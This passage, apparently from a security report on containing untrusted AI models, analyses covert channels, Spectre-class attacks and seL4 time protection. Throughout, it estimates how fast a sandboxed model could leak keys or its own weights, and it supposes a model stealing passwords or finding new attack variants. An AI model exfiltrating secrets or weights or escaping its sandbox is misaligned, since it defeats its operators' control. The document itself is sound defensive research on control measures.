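The shared-kernel estimate is 0.6 thousandths of a bit, above the shuffled bound of 0.1 thousandths. But the researchers' tool can't reliably resolve anything smaller than about one thousandth of a bit, so they treat the result as negligible and don't count it as a leak, though one that small could exist.

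Whether a residual leak of 0.3 bits per second would be negligible depends on the secret. A 256-bit encryption key would take about 14 minutes to leak at that rate, compared with two-thirds of a second at the unprotected rate. The residual leak would have carried about 150 bits during the roughly 255,000 rounds of the protected test alone. A large model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Leaking those weights would take about 640 years through the unprotected channel and about 845,000 years through the residual leak.

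### Published rates for other channels

Researchers who try to make channels fast get much higher rates, and four papers illustrate the range. *Flush+Flush* (2015) compares three ways of signalling through a cache, the fastest of which set a record at the time. *Lord of the Ring(s)* (2021) uses the ring-shaped connection between an Intel processor's cores. *Exploiting Decompression Latency for Covert Channels in Inter-Line-Compressed LLCs* (late 2026) examines a last-level cache design that compresses its contents, so some data take longer to unpack. *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (late 2026) measures a channel between programs on Nvidia graphics processors, which do most of the computation for AI models.

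| Year | Hardware | Published rate | Conditions | Laboratory best? | Time for a terabyte | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | x86 cache | 4.0 Mbit/s | programs share memory; 0.84% error | yes | 23 days | *Flush+Flush* |
| 2015 | x86 cache | 0.54 Mbit/s | no shared memory; 0.14% error | no, a comparison method | 170 days | *Flush+Flush* |
| 2019 | Intel Haswell, shared kernel | 395 bit/s | one core; simple encoding | no | 640 years | Ge and colleagues |
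| 2021 | Intel Skylake, ring connection | 4.14 Mbit/s | different cores; no shared memory | yes | 22 days | *Lord of the Ring(s)* |
| 2026 | Compressed last-level cache | 2.9 Mbit/s | 0.98% error; excludes set-up and calibration | yes | 32 days | *Exploiting Decompression Latency for Covert Channels in Inter-Line-Compressed LLCs* |
| 2026 | Nvidia H100 | 44 Mbit/s | many pairs of senders and receivers; under 1% error | yes | 2 days | *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* |

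The last column assumes that the sender sustains the published rate. Sending a key would take less than a second in every row.

These numbers can't be fairly ranked against each other. Fayolle, De Almeida Braga, Geimer and Maurice (2026), in *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect*, reviewed 83 papers on attacks of this kind and found an average of 5.72 evaluation flaws per paper. They warn against comparing rates from a controlled laboratory machine with rates from a busy cloud server. Papers also define error rate differently. Some count only flipped bits, while others also count missing or extra bits.

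Errors can greatly reduce how much information a channel carries. If a channel flips 1% of its bits at random, each raw bit can carry at most about 0.92 bits of information. At 20%, a rate that Fayolle and colleagues use as an example, the limit is about 0.28. Some papers also report results in different units. *On Abnormal Execution Timing of Conditional Jump Instructions* (2026) reports up to 5 bits in about 1,239 clock cycles at 95.46% accuracy, then compares this with an earlier channel's 858 kilobits per second at 5.85% error.

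The channels can work outside the laboratory. Fayolle and colleagues also describe a cache channel designed for the cloud that sends tens of kilobytes per second with no observable errors. The guide in *The Rainbow Books* reports that interference from other programs slowed typical channels in older operating systems by at most about 75%. It therefore advises evaluators to calculate the maximum rate as if the sender and receiver had the machine to themselves.

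A better reason for optimism is that megabit rates generally need a sender and receiver that run at the same time, but the seL4 confidentiality proof covers only domains that take turns on a single core. Ge and colleagues' slice length allows only 500 rounds per second, so a sender would need to transmit 2,000 bits per turn to reach a megabit per second. A sandbox that spreads its domains across several cores or lets them share a graphics processor loses this advantage, and a terabyte of weights could then leak in weeks or days at the published rates.

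### The limits of the 1980s

The US Defense Department's guideline considered a covert channel's rate high above 100 bits per second and usually acceptable below 1 bit per second. It also advised that systems be able to log the use of channels faster than 0.1 bits per second. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* (Proctor and Neumann, 1992) explains how these numbers applied to different classes of system. In class B2, designers had to avoid storage channels faster than 1 bit per second, but timing channels had no limit. Class B3 extended the rules to timing channels. The highest class, A1, also required designers to use formal methods to search for channels, though the paper notes that these methods tend to miss timing channels.

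By these standards, Ge and colleagues' unprotected channel has high bandwidth. The possible residual leak is slow enough to be acceptable in most settings but fast enough that the system should be able to log its use. But logging would be difficult. The guide in *The Rainbow Books* says that auditing is impractical for some timing channels that work through shared hardware. Even when a log shows that a program used a channel, it generally can't show what leaked, because the sender can encrypt the message first.

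A designer can meet such limits by making each use of a channel take longer or by adding noise, but both may slow honest users down. Moskowitz and Kang describe a database in which an update succeeds only if every user with higher clearance accepts it. A high-level user can signal to a low-level one by accepting or refusing. To hide the signal, the system can refuse updates at random. But by their formula, if there are 13 other users and each refuses 35% of the time, an honest low-level user needs about 640 attempts on average to make one update. Other defences can slow the system much less. According to the guide, blurring the clocks that programs could read reduced performance by only 5 to 6% on one computer of the period.

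The guide acknowledges that no specific policy justifies a limit of 1 bit or a tenth of a bit per second, and it uses two examples to show that the right limit depends on the data. In the first, a system holds up to 10,000 secret satellite images of about two million bits each. The guide considers even a leak of 10,000 bits per second tolerable there, because it would release only about 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection. In the second, a system generates 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for eight hours. At a tenth of a bit per second, a key leaks in under 11 minutes, so the guide suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second, at which a key expires before it has fully leaked. The basic statement of the current US control, which CSF Tools reproduces, sets no numerical limit.

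### Small secrets, many copies and long runs

Proctor and Neumann reject rate limits for most systems that handle classified data, arguing that a slow channel delays a leak without preventing it. Some secrets are only one bit long, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question. A channel so noisy that it carries a millionth of a bit per second would still reveal the answer in less than twelve days. In another of their examples, a channel sends one raw bit every thousand seconds, and each bit has a 75% chance of being right. If the sender keeps repeating the answer, the receiver can be 99% confident of it in about five hours.

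They allow some exceptions, including information that stops being secret before it could leak. They also point out the mistake in leaving open the channels that developers find too hard to close, since those channels can still be easy to use. Their solution was to stop sharing processors between levels of secrecy and to connect separate processors through carefully designed disks and networks.

Moskowitz and Kang show that a channel with zero capacity can still leak a short secret. In their example, the first bit takes one unit of time to send, the second takes two, the third four, and so on, with no errors. The capacity is zero because the average rate falls towards zero as the message gets longer, but a four-bit message still gets through in 15 units of time. They propose adding a "small message criterion", which specifies how many bits may leak, within what time and with what accuracy.

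The argument is convincing for passwords, keys and yes-or-no facts. It is much weaker for the weights of a large model, because the leak that remained in Ge and colleagues' test would take longer than our species has existed to transmit them. An operator who wants to protect both kinds of secret in one sandbox can't rely on a single rate limit. The operator could keep keys out of the model's domain, or replace them faster than they could leak.

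The 1980s limits also applied to each channel separately. The guide's rule of thumb is to add the rates of channels used at once, but the Defense Department criteria didn't require evaluators to do so. A model that found ten channels at 0.1 bits per second each and used them all at once would have a total rate of 1 bit per second.

The amount leaked also grows with time and with the number of copies of the model. At 0.3 bits per second, a sandbox that runs for a year could leak about 1.2 megabytes, enough for some 37,000 encryption keys. Suppose 1,200 copies, about as many as there were agents in OpenAI's July 2026 episode, each send a different part of the weights to a separate receiver, and the receivers can pool what they get. Sending the terabyte would still take about 700 years with the protections in place, but only about six months through the unprotected shared kernel.

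## Spectre-class attacks and the hardware assumption

An operator can protect small secrets such as encryption keys by keeping them in a domain that the model cannot read, so the model has nothing to send. Spectre attacks, public since 2018, weaken this precaution. In these attacks, one program makes the processor read another program's secrets, then recovers them from differences in timing. This can work even when all the trusted software is correct.

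### A wrong prediction, a discarded read and a trace

Speculative execution is work a processor does on a predicted path before checking whether the prediction was correct. If it was wrong, the processor discards the results and switches to the correct path.

Suppose a trusted program holds an encryption key and 16 records that a model may request by number. The program checks each number and refuses any above 16. When the model asks for record 1,000, the processor may wrongly predict that the check will succeed, and read whatever is in memory where record 1,000 would be. That could be part of the key. The check then fails, the processor discards what it read, and the program refuses the request as it should. But the discarded work has changed the cache in a way that can depend on the value read. The model may be able to detect that change by timing its own memory accesses, and infer the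 value from it.

Before Spectre, engineers saw wrong predictions mainly as a performance problem, according to Trujillo and Yan, in *TONTOU*, a 2026 paper from MIT.

The example shows Spectre v1, in which the processor wrongly predicts whether a program will take a branch. Spectre v2 involves indirect branches, whose destinations the program computes as it runs. The processor wrongly predicts the destination, and an attacker who can influence that prediction can make trusted code speculatively jump to instructions it would never run at that point. Most of the attacks disclosed in 2025 and 2026 are variants of Spectre v2.

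### What speculation adds for an untrusted model

A model that already holds a secret can send it without Spectre, using ordinary reads and writes, through the caches and other shared parts of the processor. Turning off speculation would leave most of those channels open.

Speculative execution matters when the model doesn't already have the secret, because a Spectre attack can let it read the secret from another program or from the kernel. The kernel is usually the most valuable target because it can access so much memory. The model must still get the secret out of the sandbox through a covert channel or its permitted outputs.

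The trusted program isn't designed to send information to the attacker, so in principle Spectre uses a side channel. But the attacker can influence what the program reads during speculative execution and what trace remains after the processor discards the results. This can make the signal far stronger than in an ordinary side channel, which is why security researchers often describe Spectre as using a covert channel.

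### The assumption that fails

The processor in seL4's formal model doesn't speculate, meaning it never makes predictions or starts work that it later discards. The noninterference theorem is about that processor, so Spectre doesn't make it false, but the theorem no longer describes the machine on which the kernel runs.

In the formal model, a program that refuses a request for record 1,000 never reads that record's memory, because the check comes first. The seL4 proof depends on many such facts, but they cover only the reads that the code makes. A speculating processor can make other reads, on paths that the code never takes, and further checking of the C code would not find them. The proof that connects the C code to the binary doesn't help either, because it also assumes that instructions run without speculation.

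The proofs of functional correctness and integrity hold up better against Spectre-class attacks. Speculation doesn't change the results a program computes, and the processor discards speculative writes, so the kernel still does what its specification says and the AI model still can't alter another domain's memory, though it could steal a password and log in. The attacks undermine confidentiality because they break the assumption that programs learn things only from the registers and memory in the formal model.

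Speculation widens the gap that the seL4 proof left by excluding timing. An ordinary timing channel can reveal only information that affects what the victim does, but with speculation a victim can also leak data it never uses, as long as the processor can reach that data while running the victim's code.

### The disclosures of 2025 and 2026

Researchers disclosed two serious attacks on Intel processors in May 2025, Training Solo and Branch Privilege Injection. Training Solo leaks kernel memory, and work on it also revealed two hardware flaws that let a virtual machine attack its host or another virtual machine. SecurityWeek reported that Intel was releasing microcode updates, which change the low-level control code inside a processor. AMD said its processors were not affected. Some Arm processors may be. Branch Privilege Injection, found by Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi at ETH Zurich, affects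 almost all Intel processors from the ninth Core generation onwards, but not AMD's or Arm's, according to PC Perspective's *All New Branch Privilege Injection For Every Intel CPU* (2025).

VMScape, also from ETH Zurich, is closer to the case of a model in a virtual machine. Kaspersky notes that earlier research on such attacks assumed the attacker already had malware on the host, which VMScape does not require.

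In August 2026, Trujillo and Yan published TONTOU, short for "time of neutralization to time of use". Many defences clear or isolate the branch predictor shortly before the kernel uses it, and Trujillo and Yan showed that an interrupt in between can refill the predictor with harmful entries. They caused wrong predictions in kernel code on recent Intel and AMD processors, but built a complete attack only for AMD's Zen 2. With current defences switched on, the attack read kernel memory with about 92% accuracy. It found the file that holds the system's hashed passwords in five of ten attempts, which took 18 minutes each on average.

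AMD told the researchers it planned a kernel patch, and CybersecAsia reports that AMD linked the problem to how Linux integrates the defence. Intel paid a bug bounty but did not consider a fix necessary. Arm classed the attack as a form of leakage that it does not actively protect against.

Branch Target Reuse followed in September 2026. It exploits just-in-time compilers, which turn a program into machine instructions while it runs. When such a compiler replaces old code with new code in the same memory, the processor may keep its predictions for the old code and so start speculating in the middle of the new code. VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (2026) describes two complete attacks on the Linux kernel. *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) lists Intel, AMD and Arm processors as affected.

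VUSec also tried the attack on GraalVM, an Oracle system with a sandbox for untrusted code. To stop Spectre, GraalVM's strictest mode adjusts every memory address just before use so that it cannot point outside the sandbox. The researchers got the processor to start speculating after the adjustment, directly at the read. They did not manage a complete attack, because GraalVM's own activity erased the old predictions too soon, but they saw no fundamental obstacle to one. This matters for verified software because a correct proof that the adjustment always comes before the read would not have prevented the processor from skipping the adjustment during speculation.

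The chip makers said that software should use existing means to prevent Branch Target Reuse, and the Linux developers and Oracle did so. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-64507 kernel* (2026) shows that a fix can take more than two months to arrive. It describes the Linux fix on 25 July and the public release of the attack code on 30 September, but the first updates it lists for Red Hat's own systems are from 12 October.

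The RISC-V findings are the most awkward for seL4, because RISC-V is one of only two processor families on which seL4 has both a confidentiality proof and a proof down to the binary. *Spectre on RISC-V Silicon* (2026) examined every commercially available RISC-V processor that runs instructions out of order (SiFive's P550 and T-Head's C910 and C920) and found them all vulnerable to a range of Spectre attacks. Many people had thought such chips too simple to be at risk, so compilers, operating systems and applications mostly had no defences. The researchers contributed patches to Linux, and SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that both makers are addressing the findings.

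A chipmaker's assurance that a chip is safe may also be wrong. AMD had said that its Zen 5 processors were not vulnerable to two flaws from July 2025, which belong to a related class that also exploits discarded work. In November 2026 it said they were vulnerable to both, and to a third flaw that may let an attacker infer data in the L1 cache. *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Google had already protected virtual machines from each other, but customers still needed to patch the systems inside them. Neither company reported any real-world attacks.

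Researchers have also demonstrated a Spectre attack on a commercial sandbox in live use. Cloudflare runs many customers' code inside one operating-system process, and *Researchers Use Remote Spectre Attack to Leak JWT From Cloudflare Worker* (Jungco, 2026) describes how one customer's program could read a login token from another's. The researchers owned both programs and had planted the token. Cloudflare had restricted precise clocks to prevent such attacks, so the researchers used network messages as a clock.

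| Attack | Where demonstrated | Published rate | Time to read a 256-bit key | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training Solo | Intel processors | up to 17 Kb/s | under 0.1 seconds | SecurityWeek |
| Spectre on RISC-V | T-Head C910 | 338 bytes/s | under 0.1 seconds | SC Media |
| Branch Target Reuse | recent Intel processors | 8 bytes/s | 4 seconds | VUSec |
| TONTOU | AMD Zen 2 | 5.47 bytes/s | 6 seconds | Trujillo and Yan |
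| Cloudflare | production servers | up to 12 bits/s | 21 seconds | Jungco |

The times in the table assume that the attacker knows where the key is. Finding it can take much longer, as the 18 minutes for TONTOU show. Even so, all of these rates are fast enough to leak keys and passwords, though much too slow for a large model's weights. A terabyte would take about 94 years at the RISC-V rate and about 5,800 years at TONTOU's. The greater danger to the weights is that a model steals a password or key that gives access to them by a faster route.

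The kernel attacks in the table targeted Linux, and it is unclear how well they would work on seL4. The seL4 kernel contains no just-in-time compiler, so Branch Target Reuse would have to target a program running on top of it. TONTOU works only if an interrupt arrives while the kernel is working, but seL4 handles most calls without interruption. Trujillo and Yan considered uninterrupted calls as a defence for Linux and judged them infeasible because the system would respond too slowly. These are good reasons to expect a small kernel to be a harder target, but they are not part of any proof about it.

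### Barriers, isolation, flushing and separation

A barrier is an instruction that stops the processor from running ahead. Developers can put one after a check so that the processor waits for the outcome before it reads anything. This loses the speed gained from speculation, so they usually add barriers only where the code looks dangerous, and they can miss some dangerous places. RISC-V has no dedicated barrier. As a stopgap, *Spectre on RISC-V Silicon* identified existing instructions that happen to stop speculation on the chips it tested.

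Barriers have also failed where developers used them. AMD at first recommended a barrier before every indirect branch, but researchers showed that this was not enough. AMD then adopted retpoline, a technique that replaces indirect branches with a sequence whose prediction is harmless. An attack called Retbleed bypassed retpoline, and another attack, Inception, defeated the defence that AMD introduced in response. TONTOU has since defeated that defence's replacement on Zen 2. AMD acknowledged in its *Technical guidance for mitigating branch type confusion* that the existing Spectre v2 defences did not cover every case of that weakness.

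Predictor isolation stops ordinary programs from training the predictions that the processor makes in the kernel. Recent Intel and AMD processors do this with little help from software. But on Intel, researchers found that a program could still influence the kernel's predictions through the record of recent branches, which the isolation did not cover. Intel added protection for that record. Training Solo then showed that the kernel's own branches can train a wrong prediction, so the training does not have to cross the boundary that the isolation protects. Branch Privilege Injection exploited a delay in the predictor's updates, and SecurityWeek reports that it broke protections that had held for nearly six years. *Exploiting Inaccurate Branch History in Side-Channel Attacks* (2025) also demonstrated attacks across the boundary between ordinary programs and the kernel with all Spectre defences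 on.

Flushing the predictor erases all its training, regardless of which code trained it. This is more thorough than isolation but slows the processor more, because the predictor has to be trained again from scratch. Trujillo and Yan say that flushing on every entry to the kernel carries a large performance penalty. For Branch Target Reuse, the Linux developers limited the slowdown by flushing only when new code replaces old code that has already run.

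Flushing also depends on the hardware working as its maker says. Wikner (2024), in *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation*, found that faulty microcode on two Intel designs caused the flush to leave some predictions in place. The timing of the flush matters too. TONTOU suggests clearing the predictor a second time when an interrupt ends, which looks workable on AMD. On Intel, the usual clearing could make the attack more reliable because it leaves the predictor in the same state every time, as MIT EECS's *New type of attack can slip past the defenses* explains. Newer Intel chips have an instruction that should avoid this.

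Keeping secrets out of a program's address space, the memory it can refer to, can protect them even when the processor predicts wrongly. If the trusted program in the earlier example had no key in its memory, a wrong prediction could not lead it to one. This protection requires more separate processes, which take longer to start and use more memory, so Cloudflare puts many customers in one process. After the attack, it strengthened its use of hardware keys that deny one customer's code access to another's memory, but it says this reduces the risk from Spectre without removing it. Even with separate processes, the AMD Zen 5 flaws may reveal data from other processes that have used the same core.

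Separation is the most convincing of these defences against an untrusted model, because it limits what a successful attack can reach, even if nobody foresaw the attack. An operator can strengthen the separation by putting keys on a different machine. The other defences have a poor record, so it would be unwise to treat any current set of patches as complete, especially against a model that can search for new variants itself.

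The seL4 proof assumes that the hardware leaks nothing outside the formal model, but processor makers' responses to TONTOU and Branch Target Reuse mostly leave prevention to software. Neither the proof nor the processor makers currently guarantee that this assumption holds, so some researchers want formal contracts that state what a processor may leak under speculation.

### Whether closing the covert channel also stops Spectre

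A Spectre attack needs a trace that the attacker can observe, so an operating system that closes its covert channels might defeat Spectre without having to control speculation. If the trace could never reach the attacker, new ways of causing wrong predictions would also achieve nothing.

The argument works when the victim is a program in another domain that takes turns with the model on one core. The victim's discarded work leaves traces in the caches and predictors during the victim's turn. If the kernel resets them before the model runs, the model can't measure those traces. The kernel also has to hide any variation in when the victim's turn ends or its reply arrives, since discarded work can affect those times too.

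Resetting the cache alone would not be enough. *iEnFlow* (Rong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a Spectre attack on Apple processors in which the leak comes from the branch predictor itself. One AMD bulletin describes timing differences caused by competition for resources inside the processor, and another describes a similar effect that an attacker in the same process can measure. AMD regards both as new ways to observe known kinds of attack, but they still mean that a defence has to deal with every part of the processor that discarded work can affect, including parts that its maker has not documented.

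Protection between domains does nothing if the victim and the attacker share a domain. In Cloudflare's case, both programs ran in the same process, so the operating system had no boundary at which to intervene.

The kernel is a harder case because a kernel call runs during the model's own turn and returns to the model without a domain switch. If the kernel speculatively reads another domain's secret during the call, the trace is still there when the model resumes. A flush that happens only on a domain switch comes too late to remove it. In TONTOU and the Linux attacks in Branch Target Reuse, an ordinary program gets the kernel to leak to it directly in this way.

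Giving each domain its own copy of the kernel, as Ge and colleagues did, is not enough if that copy can still reach other domains' memory. Closing the channels between domains would then protect the model's neighbours from each other's programs but not from the kernel that serves them. Preventing this would require either a kernel that cannot address other domains' secrets while it handles the model's calls, or a flush on every return from the kernel as well as on every domain switch.

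## Time protection: flushing, partitioning and padding

Time protection is a set of operating-system mechanisms that close the timing channels between domains by preventing one domain's activity from affecting how fast another runs. Ge and colleagues designed it and built it into an experimental version of seL4. Whenever domains share a part of the processor that holds hidden state, their design requires the operating system either to divide that part between the domains or to reset it to a fixed condition before the next domain runs.

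The kernel does this without help from the programs it isolates, so it doesn't depend on an untrusted model's cooperation. By contrast, some processors let a program lock its secrets into a reserved part of the cache. That can protect an encryption program from other programs, but a model leaking a secret deliberately wouldn't use it. Another idea is to take away the receiver's clock. Ge and colleagues consider this infeasible except in extremely constrained settings, and the Cloudflare attack, which used network messages as a clock, supports their view.

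### Five requirements

Whether the kernel should divide a part or reset it depends on where the part is. Programs on different cores can use the last-level cache at the same time, so there is no gap between turns in which to reset it, and the kernel has to divide it. Inside a core, most processors give the kernel no way to divide the L1 caches, the TLB or the branch predictor, so it has to reset them. Ge and colleagues turn this into five requirements:

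1. When domains take turns on a core, the kernel resets the core's hidden state at every switch between them, unless the hardware can divide that state.
2. Each domain has its own copy of the kernel's code and stack, and of as much of the kernel's global data as possible.
3. The kernel accesses any data that the copies still share in a way that does not depend on what earlier domains did.
4. Every reset takes as long as the slowest possible reset.
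5. During a domain's turn, the only interrupts that can arrive are its own and the timer's.

The last requirement is less restrictive than the seL4 confidentiality proof's assumption that every interrupt except the timer's is off. Under time protection, each device's interrupt can belong to one domain, and the kernel holds it back until that domain's turn. An agent can therefore sleep until a network reply arrives instead of repeatedly checking for it. In the interrupt test described earlier, partitioning interrupts this way reduced the leak from 0.9 bits per time slice to 0.5 millibits (thousandths of a bit), which is consistent with no leak.

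### Cache colouring

The kernel controls where a program's data goes in a cache only indirectly, by choosing which physical memory the program gets. It hands out memory in pages, usually of 4 KiB (4,096 bytes), and a page's physical address determines which part of the cache its data can occupy. Pages that compete for the same part have the same colour. If the kernel gives two domains pages of different colours, neither can push the other's data out of the cache.

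The number of colours is

$$\text{colours} = \frac{S}{w \times P},$$

where $S$ is the size of the cache, $P$ is the size of a page, and $w$ is the cache's associativity, the number of pieces of data that fit in each of its small sections.

The second-level (L2) cache on the Haswell processor that Ge and colleagues tested holds 256 KiB, and each section has room for eight pieces. Consecutive addresses go to consecutive sections, so a stretch of $256/8 = 32$ KiB of memory uses every section once, and the next 32 KiB starts again from the first. Each stretch contains eight pages, which gives

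$$\frac{256\ \text{KiB}}{8 \times 4\ \text{KiB}} = 8\ \text{colours}.$$

Pages 0, 8 and 16 have one colour, pages 1, 9 and 17 have the next, and so on. The kernel could give a model the first four colours and the receiver the other four, and each would then have half the cache to itself.

Colouring can't protect the L1 data cache on this processor. That cache holds 32 KiB, again with eight pieces per section, so the same formula gives it only one colour. L1 caches also generally use the virtual address to select the section, and the kernel doesn't control that address.

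Colouring is a rigid way to divide a cache. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, notes that the hardware fixes the number of colours and that all the portions are the same size, which leads to poor use of memory. A domain with one of eight colours gets an eighth of the cache and at most an eighth of the machine's memory, even if it needs a larger share of one than the other. The number of colours also limits the number of domains, so the Haswell could have at most eight, or 32 if the kernel coloured only the last-level cache and flushed the L2 cache at every switch. Both limits are too low for a service that runs hundreds of sandboxes on one machine.

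Domains with different colours can't share pages either, even read-only ones, so each needs its own copy of any common program code. This also complicates data exchange between domains. Sethu (2025) tried several remedies on a RISC-V processor in *A Usable System Model for Time Protection*. Copying the data from one domain's memory to the other's at each domain switch leaked nothing measurable beyond the data itself, but it slowed the switch substantially. Reserving colours for shared data is wasteful on typical Arm boards, which have only 16 colours according to *Where are we with Time Protection* (Sison, 2026).

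### A kernel for each domain

In seL4, the kernel keeps its records about a program in memory that the program supplies, so colouring a domain's memory also colours most of the kernel's data. It does not colour the kernel's own code and global data. In the shared-kernel test, a channel through these carried 395 bits per second even though the two programs had separate colours.

Ge and colleagues therefore added an operation that clones the kernel. When the machine starts, the first program sorts the free memory by colour into one pool for each domain. It copies the kernel into each pool, starts a program there and assigns that program to the pool's copy of the kernel. The division is permanent if the first program then destroys itself, but if it keeps running, it can later remove a copy and give the memory to another domain. Cloning requires a capability, which the first program can withhold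 from all other programs.

With cloning, there is only one kernel to verify, and it doesn't depend on the security policy. A simpler design would have built a separate kernel for each domain into the boot image, but any change to the domains would then have changed the kernel, and someone would have had to verify it again or accept less assurance.

Making a copy takes 79 microseconds on the Haswell, compared with 257 for starting a process in Linux on the same machine. That is fast enough that an operator could create a new domain for every task an agent performs, as long as enough colours were free. However, the confidentiality proof covers only links between domains that stay fixed.

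The kernel copies still share about 9.5 KiB of data per core, mostly the scheduler's queues and the tables for handling interrupts. Ge and colleagues checked when the kernel uses each item and whether a program's private information could affect which parts of the cache the kernel touches. They found no such case, but they did the audit by hand, without a machine-checked proof. Linux has far more global data, so the same audit would be much harder there, though they see no fundamental reason it could not be done.

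### What happens at a switch

Suppose the model's time slice ends and the receiver is next. The timer interrupts the model, and the kernel then takes these steps:

1. It masks all interrupts, so that none can arrive during the switch. On x86, it also looks for any that the processor accepted just beforehand and clears them.
2. It changes to the receiver's copy of the kernel. Every copy has the same virtual address, so the kernel only has to move to the new stack and load the receiver's address-translation tables.
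3. It unmasks the interrupts that belong to the receiver.
4. It flushes the L1 caches, the TLB and the branch predictor.
5. It reads all the data that the kernel copies share, which brings that data into the L1 cache.
6. It watches the processor's clock until a fixed time has passed since the timer interrupt.
7. It sets the timer for the next slice and lets the receiver run.

The fifth step reads shared data in advance so that the model can't affect how fast the kernel finishes the switch. Without this step, the last few instructions might have to fetch that data from a slower cache or from main memory, depending on what the model had done. The time the step takes can also depend on what the model had done, so it has to come before the wait, which hides the difference.

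The wait is the padding. It also hides how long the flush took, which would otherwise reveal how much data the model had changed.

The kernel measures the wait from the timer interrupt, not from the start of the flush, so the padding can also hide the delay caused by a kernel call that the model makes just before its slice ends. Ge and colleagues make the padding long enough for the slowest such call, which addresses one of the timing channels that the seL4 confidentiality proof leaves open.

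Padding works only if the fixed time is at least as long as the slowest switch. If a switch took longer, the receiver would start late and could learn something from the delay. Ge and colleagues let an authorised program set the time, and they say that choosing it safely requires a worst-case analysis. In their tests they used 58.8 microseconds on x86 and 62.5 on Arm, about twice as long as the unpadded switches they measured.

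Padding cut the leak through the duration of the switch from about 8 millibits to 0.6 or less on x86, which is consistent with no leak. The evidence from the Arm processor is weaker. The receiver could time its own turn or the gap between turns, and each leaked 1,400 millibits before padding. With padding, the estimate for the gap was still 210 millibits. Ge and colleagues count this channel as closed because random variation alone could have produced an estimate of up to 237, but a test that noisy could have missed a fairly large leak.

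While testing the RISC-V version of time protection, Sethu later found three more timing channels that it had not closed. One arose because the display hardware competed with programs for access to memory, and another from the way the kernel reset its timer. The third appeared when the kernel read scheduler data that should already have been separate for each domain. Sethu reduced this third channel with a workaround but did not find the underlying cause.

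### Six channels on two processors

Ge and colleagues tested an Intel Core i7-4770 (Haswell) and an Arm Cortex-A9. They used an already dated Arm design partly because they had not yet adapted their code to newer ones. In earlier work, they had found that recent Arm cores contain hidden state that no instruction can clear, which leaves fast channels that software can't close. The Arm results therefore come from a comparatively favourable case.

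The researchers measured how much information passed from a sender to a receiver through each of six parts of the processor while the two took turns on one core. Two of those parts belong to the branch predictor: the branch target buffer, which stores where earlier branches led, and the branch history buffer, which stores which way recent branches went.

The researchers tested each part under three conditions. The first had no defence. The second was a full flush, which cleared everything the processor allowed at each switch, including the large caches. It also turned off the data prefetcher, which loads data it predicts a program will soon need. The third was time protection, which gave each domain half the colours and a separate kernel.

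The table gives the leakage in millibits per use. The number in brackets is the 95% bound for a channel with no leak. The tool cannot resolve estimates below about 1 millibit.

| Part of the processor | x86, no defence | x86, full flush | x86, time protection | Arm, no defence | Arm, full flush | Arm, time protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 data cache | 4,000 | 0.5 (0.5) | 0.6 (0.6) | 2,000 | 1 (1) | 30.2 (39.7) |
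| L1 instruction cache | 300 | 0.7 (0.8) | 0.8 (0.5) | 2,500 | 1.3 (1.3) | 4.9 (5.2) |
| TLB | 2,300 | 0.5 (0.5) | 16.8 (23.9) | 600 | 0.5 (0.5) | 1.9 (2.2) |
| Branch target buffer | 1,500 | 0.8 (0.8) | 0.4 (0.4) | 7.5 | 4.1 (4.4) | 62.2 (73.5) |
| Branch history buffer | 1,000 | 0.5 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) | 1,000 | 0 (0.5) | 0.2 (54.4) |
| L2 cache | 2,700 | 2.3 (2.6) | 50.5 (3.7) | not given | not given | not given |

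Time protection worked most clearly on the x86 L1 data cache, where it cut the estimated leak by a factor of more than 6,000, to no more than chance would produce. It did about as well on the x86 branch predictor. In a 2018 preprint, Ge and colleagues also reported that it cut the leak through the Arm processor's L2 cache from 1,900 millibits to 1.4, again no more than chance would produce, but the published version leaves this result out.

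Some of the other results are weaker evidence than they seem. For the Arm branch target buffer, the estimated leak is 7.5 millibits without any defence and 62.2 millibits with time protection. The increase doesn't show that the defence made the leak worse, because 62.2 is below the bound. But the bound is so high that the test would probably have missed the original leak even if the defence had done nothing.

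The one clear failure is the L2 cache on x86, where time protection left a leak of 50.5 millibits, far above the bound of 3.7. Colouring had divided the cache's storage, so the researchers suspected the data prefetcher, which keeps a record of earlier memory accesses that no instruction available to them could clear. When they turned it off, the leak fell to 6.4 millibits, still above that test's bound of 4.1. They thought the rest probably came from the instruction prefetcher, which nobody can turn off. The full flush reduced the estimated leak to 2.3 millibits, just below its bound, but was much slower.

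Suppose each program gets a 10-millisecond slice, so the sender has 50 turns a second. The remaining leak of 50.5 millibits per turn would then let through about 2.5 bits a second. At that rate, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in less than two minutes, while a terabyte of model weights would take about 100,000 years. The actual rate could be higher, since the researchers usually chose simple encodings.

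Some of the successes on x86 also depend on an improvised flush. The processor had an instruction for emptying all its caches together but none for emptying only the L1 caches. The kernel therefore filled the data cache with other data and ran a long chain of jumps to fill the instruction cache. This works only if the processor replaces old contents in the expected way, which Intel does not document, and Ge and colleagues call the method brittle and potentially incomplete. (*Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022) describes a RISC-V instruction that clears all this state properly.)

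### What time protection costs

Ge and colleagues measured mostly small overheads. The slowdowns in the table are for Splash-2, a set of scientific and graphics programs, which ran with half the colours and shared the processor with an idle domain.

| Cost | x86 | Arm |
|---|---|---|
| Switch with no defence | 0.2–0.5 µs | 0.7–1.6 µs |
| Switch with a full flush | 271 µs | 414 µs |
| Switch with time protection, before padding | 30 µs | 27–31 µs |
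| Switch with time protection and padding | 58.8 µs | 62.5 µs |
| Average slowdown, with padding | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Largest slowdown, with padding | 11.1% | 7.1% |

A switch with time protection takes far longer than an ordinary one, but it happens only once per time slice. A 30-microsecond switch takes 0.3% of a 10-millisecond slice, while a full flush on x86 takes about 3% and also leaves the next program with empty caches to refill. Overhead rises as slices get shorter, and with 1-millisecond slices the padded switch on x86 would use almost 6% of the processor's time.

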